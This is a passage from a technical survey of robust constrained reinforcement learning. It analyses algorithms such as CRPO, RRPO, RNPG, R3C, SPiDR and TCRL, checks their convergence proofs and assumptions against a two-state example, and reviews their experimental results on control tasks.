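where Q(s, a) is the expected combined cost of taking a in s, including a charge for later departures from the old policy. With m constraints, κ = 2γ²m/(1 − γ)³. For one constraint and γ = 0.9, κ is 1,620, so if one action costs 10 more than another, a single update lowers its relative probability by only 0.6%.

The multiplier rule also differs from RPD's. Let Cⱼ be the amount by which constraint cost j exceeds its limit, negative if there is slack. The rule is

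λⱼ ← max( λⱼ + Cⱼ, −Cⱼ ),

and the next policy update uses the weight λⱼ + Cⱼ instead of λⱼ alone. The weight thus reacts immediately to the current violation as well as to past ones. Taking the maximum keeps it from becoming negative.

### What the T^(−1/3) rate bounds

The main theorem covers the version that estimates costs from simulated trajectories. It uses on the order of 1/ε rounds with about ε⁻² trajectories each, so the total number of samples T is of order ε⁻³, apart from logarithmic factors. The error therefore shrinks as T^(−1/3), and a tenfold smaller error takes a thousand times as many samples. Let πₖ and Pₖ be the policy and the model in round k, and π* an optimal policy. The theorem bounds three averages over all rounds by order ε:

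- the objective cost of πₖ minus that of π*, both under Pₖ;
- the excess Cⱼ of πₖ under Pₖ, for each constraint j;
- the robust Lagrangian of πₖ minus that of π*.

None of these is the worst-case constraint cost of a policy the algorithm returns. The second is an average over rounds, so slack in some rounds can offset violations in others. It also evaluates each policy only under the model from its own round, which the adversary chose to worsen the whole Lagrangian rather than that constraint alone.

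In the two-state example, suppose every round has x = 4/19, p = 0.5 and a multiplier of 1, the point where Adversarial RCPG could also get stuck. The first two bounds hold because the average excess is zero and the policy earns 1.9, more than the 1.81 that the robustly optimal policy x = 8/19 would earn. But the worst-case utility of x = 4/19 is only 0.051.

The third average is also zero in the two-state example, because Bossens and Nitanda's proof uses the multipliers of the current round and the Lagrangian is constant at a multiplier of 1. The average looks stronger because they first define the robust Lagrangian with a maximum over the multipliers, which would be infinite for an infeasible policy.

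The theorem assumes that costs lie between −1 and 1, the process can start in any state, the uncertainty set is convex and rectangular, and for every model some policy meets the constraints with a margin. The adversary's updates use exact gradients, so T counts the update iterations but not the samples needed to estimate the gradients.

The uncertainty set must also fit inside 1-norm balls with a radius on the order of (1 − γ)/(κ log A), where A is the number of actions. If the unspecified constant is 1, the radius is about 0.00009 for γ = 0.9, one constraint and two actions. The sets in Bossens's earlier experiments had radii between 0.03 and 0.7.

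### The faster rates with exact gradients

Bossens and Nitanda claim that, with exact values and gradients, the error in the robust Lagrangian shrinks as 1/T, up to the adversary's error. If the objective also rewards randomness in the policy, they claim exponential convergence, but to the optimum of that modified objective.

The proof of the 1/T rate has a weak step. The model and multipliers change each round, so the standard theorem for one fixed MDP does not apply to the policy sequence. The proof takes the policy from round k, constructs another sequence that reaches the same policy after k steps of gradient descent on the latest model alone, and applies the standard theorem to that sequence.

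Such a sequence exists for any policy and any k, because we can run gradient descent backwards. If the argument were sufficient, it would prove that every policy is nearly optimal. The standard bound contains a constant that depends on how much probability the policies in the sequence assign to optimal actions. For a bad policy, the constructed sequence must start from ever worse policies as k grows, and this constant can shrink towards zero and cancel the factor 1/k. Establishing the rate requires a proof that the constant stays away from zero, which the argument does not supply. The proof of exponential convergence uses the same construction.

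### The practical version

In their experiments, Bossens and Nitanda replaced the tables with neural networks. One network estimates the objective cost and all the constraint costs, and the policy takes several gradient steps on each batch of simulated data. The data come from the policy at the start of the batch, so the visit frequencies are slightly out of date, which the theory does not account for.

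They also restart the schedule that limits the policy's step size whenever the adversary changes substantially. When a constraint becomes active or inactive, its multiplier and the adversary's objective can both change sharply, and a policy limited to small steps may not keep up.

The comparison included robust constrained versions of two existing methods: PPO-Lagrangian, a widely used algorithm for constrained reinforcement learning, and a mirror-descent method for robust MDPs. Bossens and Nitanda report significant improvements in the penalised return, on average and in the worst case over test dynamics from the uncertainty set. Because this score subtracts a penalty for constraint violations from the return, a higher score can come from better task performance, smaller violations or both.

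## Algorithms that work on the constrained problem directly

The methods of the previous section handle the constraint through a price. The price has to settle at the right level, and even there the gradients for reward and utility can cancel at a poor policy. Primal methods keep no multiplier. After every update they check whether the current policy meets the constraints, and the answer decides what they improve next. (All numbers for the two-state example in this section are again new calculations.)

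### The switching rule of CRPO

Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, proposed constraint-rectified policy optimisation for CMDPs. Each iteration works as follows:

1. Estimate the current policy's value for the reward and for every constraint.
2. If every constraint holds to within a small tolerance, take one step that improves the reward.
3. Otherwise, pick any constraint that the policy violates by more than the tolerance, and take one step that improves it, ignoring the reward.

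The algorithm returns a random choice among the policies that passed the test in step 2. It can use any standard policy-optimisation step, and the starting policy may be infeasible. The user does not have to choose a multiplier's learning rate or cap. The rule also responds immediately to whether the constraint holds, whereas in a primal-dual method, a multiplier that has grown during a long violation keeps pushing the policy after the constraint holds again, until the multiplier has shrunk back.

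Xu and colleagues prove that, with natural policy-gradient steps, the loss of reward and the constraint violation both shrink as T^(−1/2) after T iterations. For large state spaces, where the method approximates the values, they compare this rate with a T^(−1/4) bound on the constraint violation of a primal-dual method.

We can use the same rule with robust values. In the two-state example, the rule raises x when the utility is too low and lowers x otherwise. With a small tolerance, x ends up hovering near 8/19, the best stationary policy. Gradient ascent on the Lagrangian moved away from this policy even with the matching multiplier. Near x = 8/19, the switching rule takes about 2.7 utility steps for every reward step, with the same step size for both. This ratio acts like a multiplier, but it adjusts as soon as the constraint starts or stops holding.

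With a tolerance of 0.01, the rule hovers near x = 0.377, where the guaranteed reward rises from 1.727 to 1.752 but the guaranteed utility falls from 0.1 to 0.09.

### RRPO and its reward level

Ma and colleagues, who gave the counterexample to strong duality, adapted the rule to RCMDPs under the name Rectified Robust Policy Optimization (RRPO). They objected that CRPO can oscillate near the boundary of the feasible set and does not remember the best feasible policy it has found. RRPO therefore treats the reward as one more constraint, with a threshold d₀ that the algorithm adjusts. With a tolerance δ, there are three cases:

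- **Threshold update.** If every robust utility is at least its threshold minus δ, and the robust reward is at least d₀ − δ, store the policy as the current output and set d₀ to its robust reward.
- **Constraint rectification.** If some robust utility is lower than that, take a step that improves it.
- **Objective rectification.** If only the reward is too low, take a step that improves the reward.

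Each step is a natural policy-gradient step on the chosen quantity i,

new π(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) · exp( ηQᵢ(s, a)/(1 − γ) ),

where η is the step size and Qᵢ the robust action value. The method can take Qᵢ from any robust evaluation procedure, such as temporal-difference learning with the correction term for a p-norm ball.

As printed, the threshold update changes d₀ but not the policy. A policy that passes all the tests would pass them again at the next iteration, so it would never change. If the algorithm started at x = 1 with a low d₀ in the two-state example, it would return x = 1, with a guaranteed reward of only 1.455. The convergence proof assumes a reward step in these iterations, as in CRPO, so a working implementation presumably includes one.

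### An error that more iterations do not remove

The theorem for RRPO assumes that the estimates of the robust action values are accurate, that every policy visits every state with at least some minimum frequency under its worst-case model, and that the uncertainty set has diameter c. The diameter is the largest total-variation distance between two allowed next-state distributions for the same state and action, so c = 0.5 in the two-state example.

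With a step size and an evaluation error of order T^(−1/2), the expected robust reward of the returned policy is below the optimum by at most

O(T^(−1/2)) + O(c),

and the policy misses each threshold by at most δ, which must itself be of this size. The proof gives the bound in full as

2D/(ηT) + 2ηL/(1 − γ)² + 2ε̄ + 4ℓc/(1 − γ)².

Here D is the average KL divergence between the optimal policy and the initial one, and ε̄ is the effect of evaluation errors. L measures how fast the robust values can change with the policy, and ℓ measures how fast the visit frequencies can change with the model. Only the last term is independent of T, η and the evaluation error. Apart from that term, reaching an error of ε takes on the order of ε⁻² iterations. With ε⁻² samples per evaluation, the total number of samples is of order ε⁻⁴.

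The last term comes from an argument that holds for CRPO but fails under uncertainty. With one model, a natural-gradient step on any quantity reduces the KL divergence to the optimal policy in proportion to the current policy's shortfall from the optimal one in that quantity, up to a small error. A constraint step happens only when the shortfall exceeds the tolerance, so too many constraint steps would reduce the divergence by more than its initial value, which is impossible. Many steps must therefore be reward steps, and their average reward shortfall must be small.

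This accounting averages the divergence over states, weighted by how often the optimal policy visits them. Under uncertainty, the right weights at each iteration come from the worst model for the current policy and quantity, so they keep changing. Ma and colleagues replace them with fixed weights, which adds an error of up to 2ℓc/(1 − γ)² per iteration that averaging over more iterations does not reduce.

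Their first version did not contain this term. It relied on an upper bound for the advantage function (the gain from taking one action before returning to the policy) that is wrong when the advantage is negative. The mistake emerged in public discussion on the review site OpenReview. According to the corrected paper, comments from Arnob Ghosh and Toshinori Kitamura, who have both worked on competing algorithms, helped to fix it.

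### How much the corrected theorem guarantees

In the two-state example, the smallest valid ℓ is about 0.4, which makes the last term about 3.2. Reward values in this example never exceed 2, so the theorem guarantees nothing, although the switching rule works well. With γ = 0.99, the term is 40,000ℓc. For ℓ = 1, the bound improves on the trivial range of 0 to 100 only if the diameter is below 0.0025.

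The guarantee also does not show that RRPO improves on an algorithm that ignores the uncertainty. If rewards and utilities lie between 0 and 1, switching between models in the set changes a policy's value by at most γc/(1 − γ)². An exact solution of the nominal CMDP therefore falls short of the robust optimum and the thresholds by at most this amount, which is smaller than the last term of the theorem whenever ℓ exceeds γ/4. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that learning from the nominal model alone also leads to a constant error, and that CRPO should have a similar bound. Any evidence that RRPO has an advantage comes from the experiments.

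The same term explains why the theorem does not contradict the hardness result for RCMDPs with many constraints. In those RCMDPs, the adversary freely chooses the state that follows the first step, so c = 1. At γ = 0.9, an algorithm has to get within 0.368 of the optimum to decide whether the formula has a solution. The states the adversary chooses between take up 9% of the discounted time, so ℓ is at least 0.09 and the last term of the theorem is at least 36.

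### The gridworld and Mountain Car

Ma and colleagues compared RRPO with the non-robust CRPO on two tasks, with γ = 0.99, 2-norm uncertainty sets and three random seeds.

The first task is a 4-by-6 grid with a short path to the target past dangerous blocks and a longer, safer path. The agent receives a reward of 1 for reaching the target, −1 for entering a block and −0.1 for any other move. Entering a block or leaving the grid incurs a cost of 1, and the discounted cost must stay below 0.2. Moves always succeeded during training, but in the test each move slipped with probability 0.2. After a million training steps with δ = 0.01, CRPO had learned the short path and RRPO had learned the longer one.

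In Mountain Car, a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The agent loses 1 per step until it reaches the goal, and each step at a speed above 0.06 costs 1, with a limit of 4 on the discounted cost. RRPO and CRPO both learned to reach the goal within the limit under the nominal gravity of 0.0025. When gravity increased to 0.003, RRPO had a much lower cost than CRPO.

This experiment does not test a worst-case guarantee, because the uncertainty set had a radius of only 0.0002. Mountain Car is deterministic, so a change in gravity moves all the probability from one next state to another, a 2-norm distance of about 1.41, which is far outside the uncertainty set. The researchers chose the radius by hand from five values between 0.00001 and 0.001. Larger radii made the policy too cautious and smaller ones made it behave like the non-robust policy, so the radius served to adjust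 the policy's caution rather than to describe how the environment might change.

A third experiment used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, with a limit on energy use and two million training steps. A robust policy gradient without the constraint produced the fastest runner, but it used too much energy. RRPO stayed within the limit and earned more reward than a robust primal-dual method. The researchers also ran CRPO with robust values to isolate the effect of remembering the best policy. The reward of CRPO's final policy varied much more, partly because CRPO picks that policy at random.

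### Minimising the larger of two terms

Ganguly and colleagues replace the switch with a single objective. They work with costs between 0 and 1. Let J₀ be the robust objective cost, Jₙ the robust cost for constraint n, bₙ its limit and H = 1/(1 − γ) the largest possible cost. Their algorithm, robust natural policy gradient (RNPG), minimises

max{ J₀(π)/M, maxₙ [ Jₙ(π) − bₙ ] }.

The paper writes λ for M, but M is a fixed large number, not a multiplier. If the policy satisfies all the constraints, the first term is larger and the algorithm reduces the objective. If the policy clearly violates a constraint, the second term is larger and the algorithm reduces the largest violation. As M grows, the rule approaches CRPO's.

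With M = 2H/ε, a policy that minimises this expression violates every constraint by less than ε, because a larger violation would make the expression at least ε, and the optimal feasible policy keeps it at or below ε/2. The minimising policy usually still violates a constraint slightly, since the two terms are usually equal at the minimum. In the two-state example, with the reward turned into a cost, M = 50 gives x = 0.398 and a guaranteed utility of 0.095.

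Each iteration evaluates all the robust costs, finds the largest term and takes a natural-gradient step to reduce it. At the end, the algorithm returns the policy with the lowest value of the expression. Ganguly and colleagues state two bounds:

- If the optimal policy stays below every limit by a known margin ξ, adding ξ to the second term and setting M = 2H/min(ξ, 1) yields a feasible policy within ε of the optimum after on the order of S log A · ε⁻² ξ⁻² (1 − γ)⁻⁴ (1 − β)⁻² iterations. (The theorem prints (1 − γ)⁻², but M contributes another factor of (1 − γ)⁻².)
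- Without a known margin, M = 2H/ε yields a policy that misses the optimum and the limits by at most ε, after on the order of ε⁻⁴ iterations.

The constant β comes from an assumption about the uncertainty set.

### What the bounds assume

Assuming a margin ξ is much stronger than assuming Slater's condition, because the optimal policy itself must have slack in every constraint. In the two-state example, the optimal policy meets the constraint exactly, so the assumption fails.

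If the uncertainty set is (s,a)-rectangular and the process can start in any state, the assumption even makes the constraints irrelevant to the optimal value. An optimal policy with slack stays feasible under small changes, so it is a local optimum of the objective alone. Kitamura and colleagues proved subgradient dominance for such sets, which implies that this local optimum is global, so no policy, feasible or not, has a lower worst-case objective cost.

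Both bounds also need a constant β below 1 such that

γP(s′ | s, a) ≤ βP°(s′ | s, a)

for every model P in the set, where P° is the nominal model. Ganguly and colleagues explain this as a requirement that the nominal model allow every transition that a perturbed model allows. It demands far more. At γ = 0.99, no transition may be more than about 1.01 times as likely as in the nominal model, so an allowed next-state distribution can differ from the nominal one by at most about 1% of the probability. Since probabilities add up to 1, β is also at least γ, and the factor (1 − β)⁻² is at least 10,000.

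The last assumption is that one policy minimises the combined expression from every starting state. Unconstrained robust MDPs with rectangular sets have such a policy, but constraints usually rule it out. In the two-state example, a process that starts in s1 collects a utility of 1 immediately, so the best policy from s1 never takes a1, while the best policy from s0 has to take it.

### Testing the bound against the hardness result

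A bound polynomial in 1/ε and the number of states seems to contradict the NP-hardness of finding a feasible policy under many constraints. The margin assumption does not resolve this, because the hard RCMDPs stay hard when every limit is raised by 0.1, and some optimal policy then has a margin of 0.1 whenever the formula has a solution.

The other two assumptions do exclude these problems. The adversary can move the process to any clause state with certainty, so at γ = 0.9 the assumptions would require the nominal model to give each clause state a probability above 0.9. This is impossible with more than one clause.

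No single policy is best from every state, either. Suppose a variable appears in one clause as "x" and in another as "not x". Starting from that variable's state, the policy that minimises the larger of the two costs chooses true and false with equal probability, but a policy that solves the whole problem through that variable has to choose one or the other. Only formulas in which every clause has a variable that always appears with the same sign avoid this conflict, and they are trivial to satisfy.

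The bounds are therefore compatible with the hardness result only because they exclude the hard cases. Their proof also has a gap. It compares the current policy with the minimiser on one particular cost and requires the minimiser to be at least as good on that cost from every state, but the assumption covers only the largest term in each state. A policy can be worse on the largest term and still better on that cost, so the bounds need a stronger assumption than the one stated.

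### Measured running times

Ganguly and colleagues compared RNPG mainly with the epigraph method of Kitamura, Kozuno and co-authors, which finds the best achievable objective value by bisection. They tested four small tasks with KL uncertainty sets and M fixed at 50. They did not use a margin ξ or check the other assumptions. The table shows the results for γ = 0.99.

| Task | Limit on the constrained quantity | RNPG | Epigraph method | RNPG, seconds | Epigraph method, seconds |
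|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| River swim | at most 42.5 | 42.2 | 48.1 | 49 | 229 |
| Garnet | at least 90 | 98.7 | 108.3 | 78 | 316 |
| Modified Frozen-Lake | at most 52.5 | 39.2 | 57.7 | 160 | 561 |
| Garbage collection | at most 52.5 | 22.1 | 55.6 | 177 | 400 |

RNPG satisfied the constraint in all four tasks, the epigraph method only in Garnet. RNPG also earned more reward in every task except river swim, where the epigraph method broke the limit. (In the three tasks other than Garnet, the values cannot be ordinary discounted sums at γ = 0.99, because RNPG's rewards add up to more than 100 although no single reward exceeds 1. Comparisons within a row are still informative.)

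RNPG was between 2.3 and 4.7 times as fast as the epigraph method. Both methods ran for 1,000 updates, which the epigraph method split into 10 rounds of 100. The speedup therefore comes from less time per update and is not evidence for RNPG's better iteration bound.

A version with neural networks balanced a pole on a cart while noise disturbed the cart's state. The constraint cost had to stay below 200. Two variants of the method had costs of 178 and 198 and rewards of about 495. CRPO with robust values trained faster than either variant and earned a reward of 488, but its cost of 213 slightly exceeded the limit. A non-robust actor-critic reached 295. The epigraph method had a cost of only 54, but its reward was 115 because it had not learned the task.

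### Trust regions

The guarantees for CRPO, RRPO and RNPG apply to a policy chosen after many iterations, and the policies along the way may violate the constraints. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Under Model Mismatch* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2024) introduced robust constrained policy optimisation (RCPO), which aims to control every update. RCPO extends trust-region methods, which limit how far the policy may move in one step so that estimates made at the old policy remain accurate.

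The extension starts by comparing an old policy π with a new policy π′. Let P′ be the worst model for π′. The robust value of π is at most its value under P′, so the gain in robust value is at least the ordinary gain under P′. For a single model, a standard lower bound on the ordinary gain is the average advantage of the new actions minus a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between the policies. Sun and colleagues apply this bound under P′ to obtain a lower bound on the gain in robust value.

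This bound is awkward to maximise, because P′ depends on the policy that the algorithm is looking for. They therefore substitute the worst model for the current policy, which is nearly as bad for policies close by. The result may no longer be a strict lower bound. Each update has two steps:

1. Find the worst model for reward by gradient descent on the transition probabilities, and choose the policy with the largest estimated gain in robust reward within a small average KL divergence of the current one.
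2. Project this policy onto the set of policies that satisfy the robust constraint.

An older method, constrained policy optimisation, does both steps at once by searching the trust region for the best feasible policy. If the current policy violates the constraint badly, the trust region may contain no feasible policy. Separating the steps avoids this problem.

The two-state example shows how the projection works, assuming it uses the usual linear estimate of the utility at the current policy. The first update moves x from 0.1, where the robust utility is 0.025, to 0.409, where it is 0.097. This still violates the constraint slightly because the true utility curve bends below the linear estimate. The second update moves x almost exactly to 8/19. From then on, every reward step lowers x and the projection restores it.

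For each update, Sun and colleagues prove bounds on the change in worst-case reward and on the constraint violation under any model in the set. They report that the method works on several constrained tasks. It applies to continuous state spaces, where it learns the worst model as a parametrised reweighting of the nominal one. The bounds compare each policy with the previous one and with the constraint threshold, so they do not limit how far the final policy can be from the best robust one.

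## Continuous control when the simulator differs from the real system

A robot's joint angles, speeds and motor commands vary continuously, so no table can hold a value for every state, and the robust Bellman equation takes its minimum over distributions on infinitely many next states. Designers replace this minimum with something they can compute by comparing a few perturbed simulators, training an adversary alongside the policy, or adding a penalty where the simulator seems unreliable. The theorems for finite problems do not apply here, so the evidence for these methods comes mostly from tests.

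### Why the finite theorems no longer apply

Several guarantees for RCMDPs divide by the smallest probability of starting in any state. With continuous states this probability is zero, so the bounds are infinite. Norm-ball uncertainty sets also fail, because many physics simulators are deterministic. In such a simulator, a slight change in a pole's mass or in Mountain Car's gravity moves all the probability to a different next state, which is the largest possible distance between two distributions.

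A range of physical parameters, such as mass or length, is a more natural way to describe the uncertainty. But the same mass governs the motion in every state, so the resulting uncertainty set is not rectangular. Most methods ignore this and let the adversary pick a new mass at every step.

### A minimum over three simulators

Mankowitz and colleagues built the first widely tested version in 2020. For a deterministic policy π, they use one backup for the reward value V and another for the cost value C:

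V(s) ← r(s, π(s)) + γ min over P of E[V(s′)]

C(s) ← c(s, π(s)) + γ max over P of E[C(s′)]

The two backups have separate adversaries, and each backup is a contraction, so V − λC also converges for a fixed policy and multiplier λ. The theorem covers only policy evaluation and does not show that the policy or the multiplier converges.

In practice, the uncertainty set is a list of three simulators, one of them nominal. Training works as follows:

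1. The agent takes an action in the nominal simulator. Every simulator on the list also computes where the same action would have led from the same state.
2. The target for V uses the next state with the lowest estimated reward value, and the target for C uses the one with the highest estimated cost.
3. The policy improves V − λC, and λ rises when the worst-case cost estimate exceeds the limit.

If the simulator is deterministic, one sampled next state gives the whole distribution, so the minimum over the list is exact apart from errors in the value estimates. In a noisy simulator, the lowest of three sampled values is on average at or below the lowest of the three expected values, so the method would be more pessimistic than intended.

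The agent acts only in the nominal simulator, so the data show where a heavier pole would move in one step but not what happens over a whole run with that pole. Mankowitz and colleagues use this to explain why λ sometimes stayed positive even though the policy met the constraint in the nominal simulator.

The full version, R3C, is robust in both reward and constraint, and RC is robust in the constraint alone. The comparison versions were R (robust in reward alone), C (not robust), and SR3C, which averages the reward value over the simulators but takes the worst case for cost. The averaging came from earlier work without constraints. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019) found that both worst-case and averaged training outperformed non-robust training in nine simulated domains with perturbed dynamics.

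### The 2020 results

The six tasks came from the Real-World Reinforcement Learning suite, a set of simulated control problems with optional constraints. A cart had to swing up a pole and balance it without letting the pole move too fast near the top. A two-legged walker had a limit on joint speed, and a four-legged robot had a limit on joint angles.

| Task and perturbed parameter | Nominal value | Training values | Range of test values |
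|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole, slider damping | 0.001 | 0.001, 1.7, 1.9 | 1.0 to 2.6 |
| Cart and pole, joint damping | 0 | 0, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.0025 to 0.035 |
| Cart and pole, pole mass | 0.1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.8 |
| Four-legged robot, shin length | 0.25 | 0.25, 0.625, 0.70 | 0.85 to 1.2 |
| Walker, thigh length | 0.225 | 0.225, 0.20, 0.17 | 0.148 to 0.21 |
| Walker, torso length | 0.3 | 0.3, 0.32, 0.34 | 0.42 to 0.57 |

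The researchers added each version except SR3C to both D4PG and DMPO, then two of the leading algorithms for continuous control. They added SR3C only to D4PG. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps and had a maximum return of 1,000. The score, or penalised return, was the return minus 1,000 times the amount by which the average cost per step exceeded the limit. The next table gives averages over all tasks and test values, with five training runs per algorithm.

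| Version | Return, D4PG / DMPO | Excess cost, D4PG / DMPO | Penalised return, D4PG / DMPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| C (not robust) | 673 / 599 | 0.18 / 0.19 | 491 / 411 |
| R (reward only) | 708 / 686 | 0.17 / 0.19 | 542 / 500 |
| RC (constraint only) | 684 / 674 | 0.11 / 0.12 | 579 / 556 |
| SR3C (average reward, worst-case cost) | 723 / not run | 0.12 / not run | 601 / not run |
| R3C (both) | 734 / 752 | 0.10 / 0.10 | 635 / 653 |

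Making only the reward robust hardly reduced the violations, but making the constraint robust cut them by more than a third. R3C still violated the constraints, with an average excess of 0.10, and the limit was only 0.1 or 0.115 in five of the six tasks. In the task with different thigh lengths, however, the DMPO versions of R3C and RC stayed so far below the limit that Mankowitz and colleagues suspected the solution was overly conservative.

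Most of the tests went beyond the training set, so the violations do not contradict the theory. Only 16 of the 55 test values lie between the smallest and largest training values for their parameter, and all the shin and torso lengths lie outside their training ranges. The experiment therefore measured how well the policies extrapolate, not how they perform in the worst case over the training set.

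### A penalty where simulators disagree

As and colleagues, whose robot exceeded its cost budget after ordinary domain randomisation, also compute several next states for the same state and action. Their method, SPiDR, takes the spread between these states instead of the worst one. It rests on a bound for the cost in the real system P*:

C(π, P*) ≤ average over simulators P of { C(π, P) + [γL/(1 − γ)] · W(P, P*) }.

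W is the Wasserstein distance between the simulator's next-state distribution and the real system's, averaged over the states and actions that the policy visits in the simulator. L is the maximum rate at which the real system's future cost changes with the state.

Computing L or W requires data from the real system. SPiDR therefore uses an ensemble of randomly chosen simulators to predict the next state, sums the variances of the state's components across the ensemble, and adds a fixed multiple of this sum to the cost at every step. Any algorithm for ordinary CMDPs can then train the policy. If the penalty is at least as large as the term it replaces, a policy that meets the budget in the penalised problem also meets it on the real system.

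If all the simulators lack the same effect, such as a kind of tyre slip, the variance between them may be small even where the real car behaves differently. The bound also needs a finite L. The robot's cost jumps from 0 to 1 when a joint passes 75% of its limit, so in general its future cost jumps there too, and no finite L exists. The good results on the robot are therefore experimental evidence, since the theorem does not apply to it.

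The SPiDR results are among the few on physical machines. SPiDR kept the Unitree Go1 robot and the remote-controlled car within their budgets, with ten trials per policy on the robot and five on the car. It earned about as much reward as domain randomisation on the robot and more on the car, where its slower driving avoided overshooting the target. For comparison, As and colleagues also tested RAMU, an older method that weights bad models more heavily than good ones without optimising only for the worst case. With RAMU, the robot followed its commands in only 12% of trials and fell in the rest, but this is weak evidence against the method because it was run with its default settings.

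In simulation, SPiDR satisfied the constraints in all six tasks, whereas domain randomisation and training on the nominal model both failed in all six. RAMU did about as well as SPiDR on the Real-World Reinforcement Learning tasks. In the car task, where the training simulator left out effects present in the test simulator, only SPiDR satisfied the constraint. An ensemble of eight simulators was enough to satisfy the constraint in the three tasks where the researchers varied the ensemble size, and using up to 32 added little training time.

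### Wrong observations are a different problem

Much recent work on robust control perturbs the observations but not the dynamics. The true state is s, but the policy receives a slightly different s′′ and acts on it. The system then moves from s according to the usual transition probabilities. An attacker who chooses s′′ can only make the policy take an action it would have taken at some nearby observation.

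In the two-state example, protecting a policy against one kind of perturbation may not protect it against the other (the numbers here are new calculations). Suppose a faulty sensor may report s1 when the system is in s0. A policy that takes a1 with probability 4/19 whatever the sensor reports is unaffected by this fault, but its utility falls to 0.051 if p is 0.75. A second policy takes a1 with probability 8/19 when the sensor reports s0 and never when it reports s1. This policy meets the constraint for every p from 0.25 to 0.75 if the sensor is correct, but if the sensor always reports s1, the policy never takes a1 and its utility is zero.

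Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, consider observation errors that are correlated over time. Each perturbation must stay within a distance ε of zero in every component, and it can differ from the previous one only by a limited amount. This second limit grows with the size of past perturbations. The method estimates the worst-case cost with the backup

Q(s, a) ← c(s, a) + γ E[ max Q(s′, a′) ],

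where the maximum is over all actions that the policy could take if an attacker perturbed the observation of s′ by up to ε. (The printed training target has a minimum here, which would give the lowest cost, so it is presumably a misprint.) Two more constraints apply to the rewards during training. They limit the correlation between rewards at different times and the speed at which the distribution of rewards changes, to make the reward harder for an attacker to predict.

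The backup omits the correlation, since the set of actions does not depend on the previous perturbation. This simplification is safe because an attacker who can pick any error within ε at each step has more choices than one limited to correlated errors, so it can do at least as much damage if both attack optimally.

The tests used a simulated ball and a simulated car, each of which had to circle in one task and run between boundaries in another. The "coupled" attacker uses correlated errors to lower reward and raise cost. The "max-cost" attacker picks the observation that leads to the highest expected cost, and its errors are not correlated over time.

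| Task | Cost under coupled attack: no robust training | Same: trained against max-cost attacks | Same: TCRL | TCRL's cost under max-cost attack | TCRL's reward without attack / under coupled attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball, circle | 75.4 | 25.3 | 3.8 | 15.6 | 669 / 709 |
| Ball, run | 241.5 | 29.3 | 1.6 | 6.6 | 1,032 / 1,155 |
| Car, circle | 2.7 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 7.6 | 161 / 177 |
| Car, run | 30.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 760 / 900 |

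TCRL had the lowest cost under the coupled attack in every task, but that attack was far from the worst case. It was meant to lower the reward and raise the cost, with less weight on cost, yet in all four tasks it raised TCRL's reward by more than it raised the cost. By that objective, it did worse than leaving the observations unchanged. The simpler max-cost attack caused three to four times as much cost, and policies trained against it were safer than TCRL under that attack. When Xu and colleagues removed the worst-case cost estimate from TCRL, the cost under the coupled attack rose in every task, to between 4.8 and 27.6, so the estimate seems to help.

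### Robustness itself as the constraint

A defence that needs less computation is to add a regulariser to the training objective, which penalises the policy for acting differently at nearby observations. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a fixed regularisation weight amounts to a fixed Lagrange multiplier. They instead adjust the weight during training, as a primal-dual method does. Their constraint requires either that the worst attack on the observations lower the return by at most a chosen fraction, or that each update not lower the worst-case return. It does not involve a separate safety cost.

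Measuring the worst-case return directly would require an optimal attacker, so they bound the loss from an attack by

[2 max |R| / (1 − γ)²] · D,

where R is the reward per step and D is the average total-variation distance between the policy's action probabilities at the true and the attacked observation. At γ = 0.99, keeping this bound below 20% of the return requires D to be at most 0.001, even if the policy earns the maximum reward at every step. The working algorithm relaxes the requirement. It replaces the largest possible reward with the largest one observed, drops the terms for the change between successive policies, and rescales the gradients.

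For each method on each of three simulated robots, the researchers used about 1,382 processor-hours to train 2,328 attackers with different settings. On the two-legged Walker2d, a fixed regularisation weight gave a return of 401 under the strongest family of attacks, while an adaptive weight gave 3,866. On HalfCheetah, the return was 3,796 with the fixed weight and 4,802 with the adaptive weight. On Hopper, the adaptive weight did slightly worse, with 1,074 against 1,129.

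However, the policies did not stay within the chosen tolerance. On Hopper, two versions with a tolerance of 20% lost 43% and 53% of their return under attack, although the tolerance applies to the discounted return and the tests summed rewards over whole episodes without discounting. Andam and colleagues also chose which agent to report for each method by its performance under attack, so a newly trained agent would probably do worse.

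### What a list of tests can show

A single test can refute a worst-case claim, because a policy that clearly breaks its limit at any pole mass in the uncertainty set is not robustly feasible. Passing every test on a finite list proves much less, and how much less depends on the untested models that lie between and beyond the tested ones.

In the two-state example, a policy with x = 0.351 passes at p = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 but has a utility of only 0.084 at p = 0.75. A single test at 0.75 would be enough to check this policy, because the utility always falls as p rises. For a robot, the most harmful parameter value may lie in the middle of the range, or the policy may fail only under some combination of mass, friction and delay. Mankowitz and colleagues changed one parameter at a time, so their tests could not reveal failures caused by such combinations.

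A bound on how fast the cost can change between models would let us use results from tested models to bound the cost on untested ones. The general bound γc/(1 − γ)² for models at total-variation distance c is too loose for this. With γ = 0.99 and costs between 0 and 1, every model in the set would have to be within about 0.0001 of a tested one to guarantee the discounted cost to within 1. For deterministic simulators, c is 1 whenever the next states differ, so the bound gives no information.

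Tests with constant parameters also do not check the rectangular worst case, in which an adversary may change the parameters at every step. A policy can therefore pass these tests at every possible mass and still fail when the mass changes between steps. If the real system's mass is constant, the tests represent it better than the rectangular worst case does.

Searching for bad cases finds more of them than testing a fixed list does, but a search may fail only because the attacker was weak, as in the TCRL experiment. Physical trials add sampling error. If a robot completes ten independent trials without a fall, its true fall rate could still be as high as 26% at the 95% confidence level.

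The largest comparison so far supports this caution. *RobustRLlib* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 robust methods, including RAMU and SPiDR, and evaluates methods under 273 perturbation settings covering dynamics, observations, actions, delays and other changes. On average the robust methods beat the standard ones, but both did markedly worse as the perturbations grew. The type of perturbation a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it did well.

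### Testing a candidate on the real system

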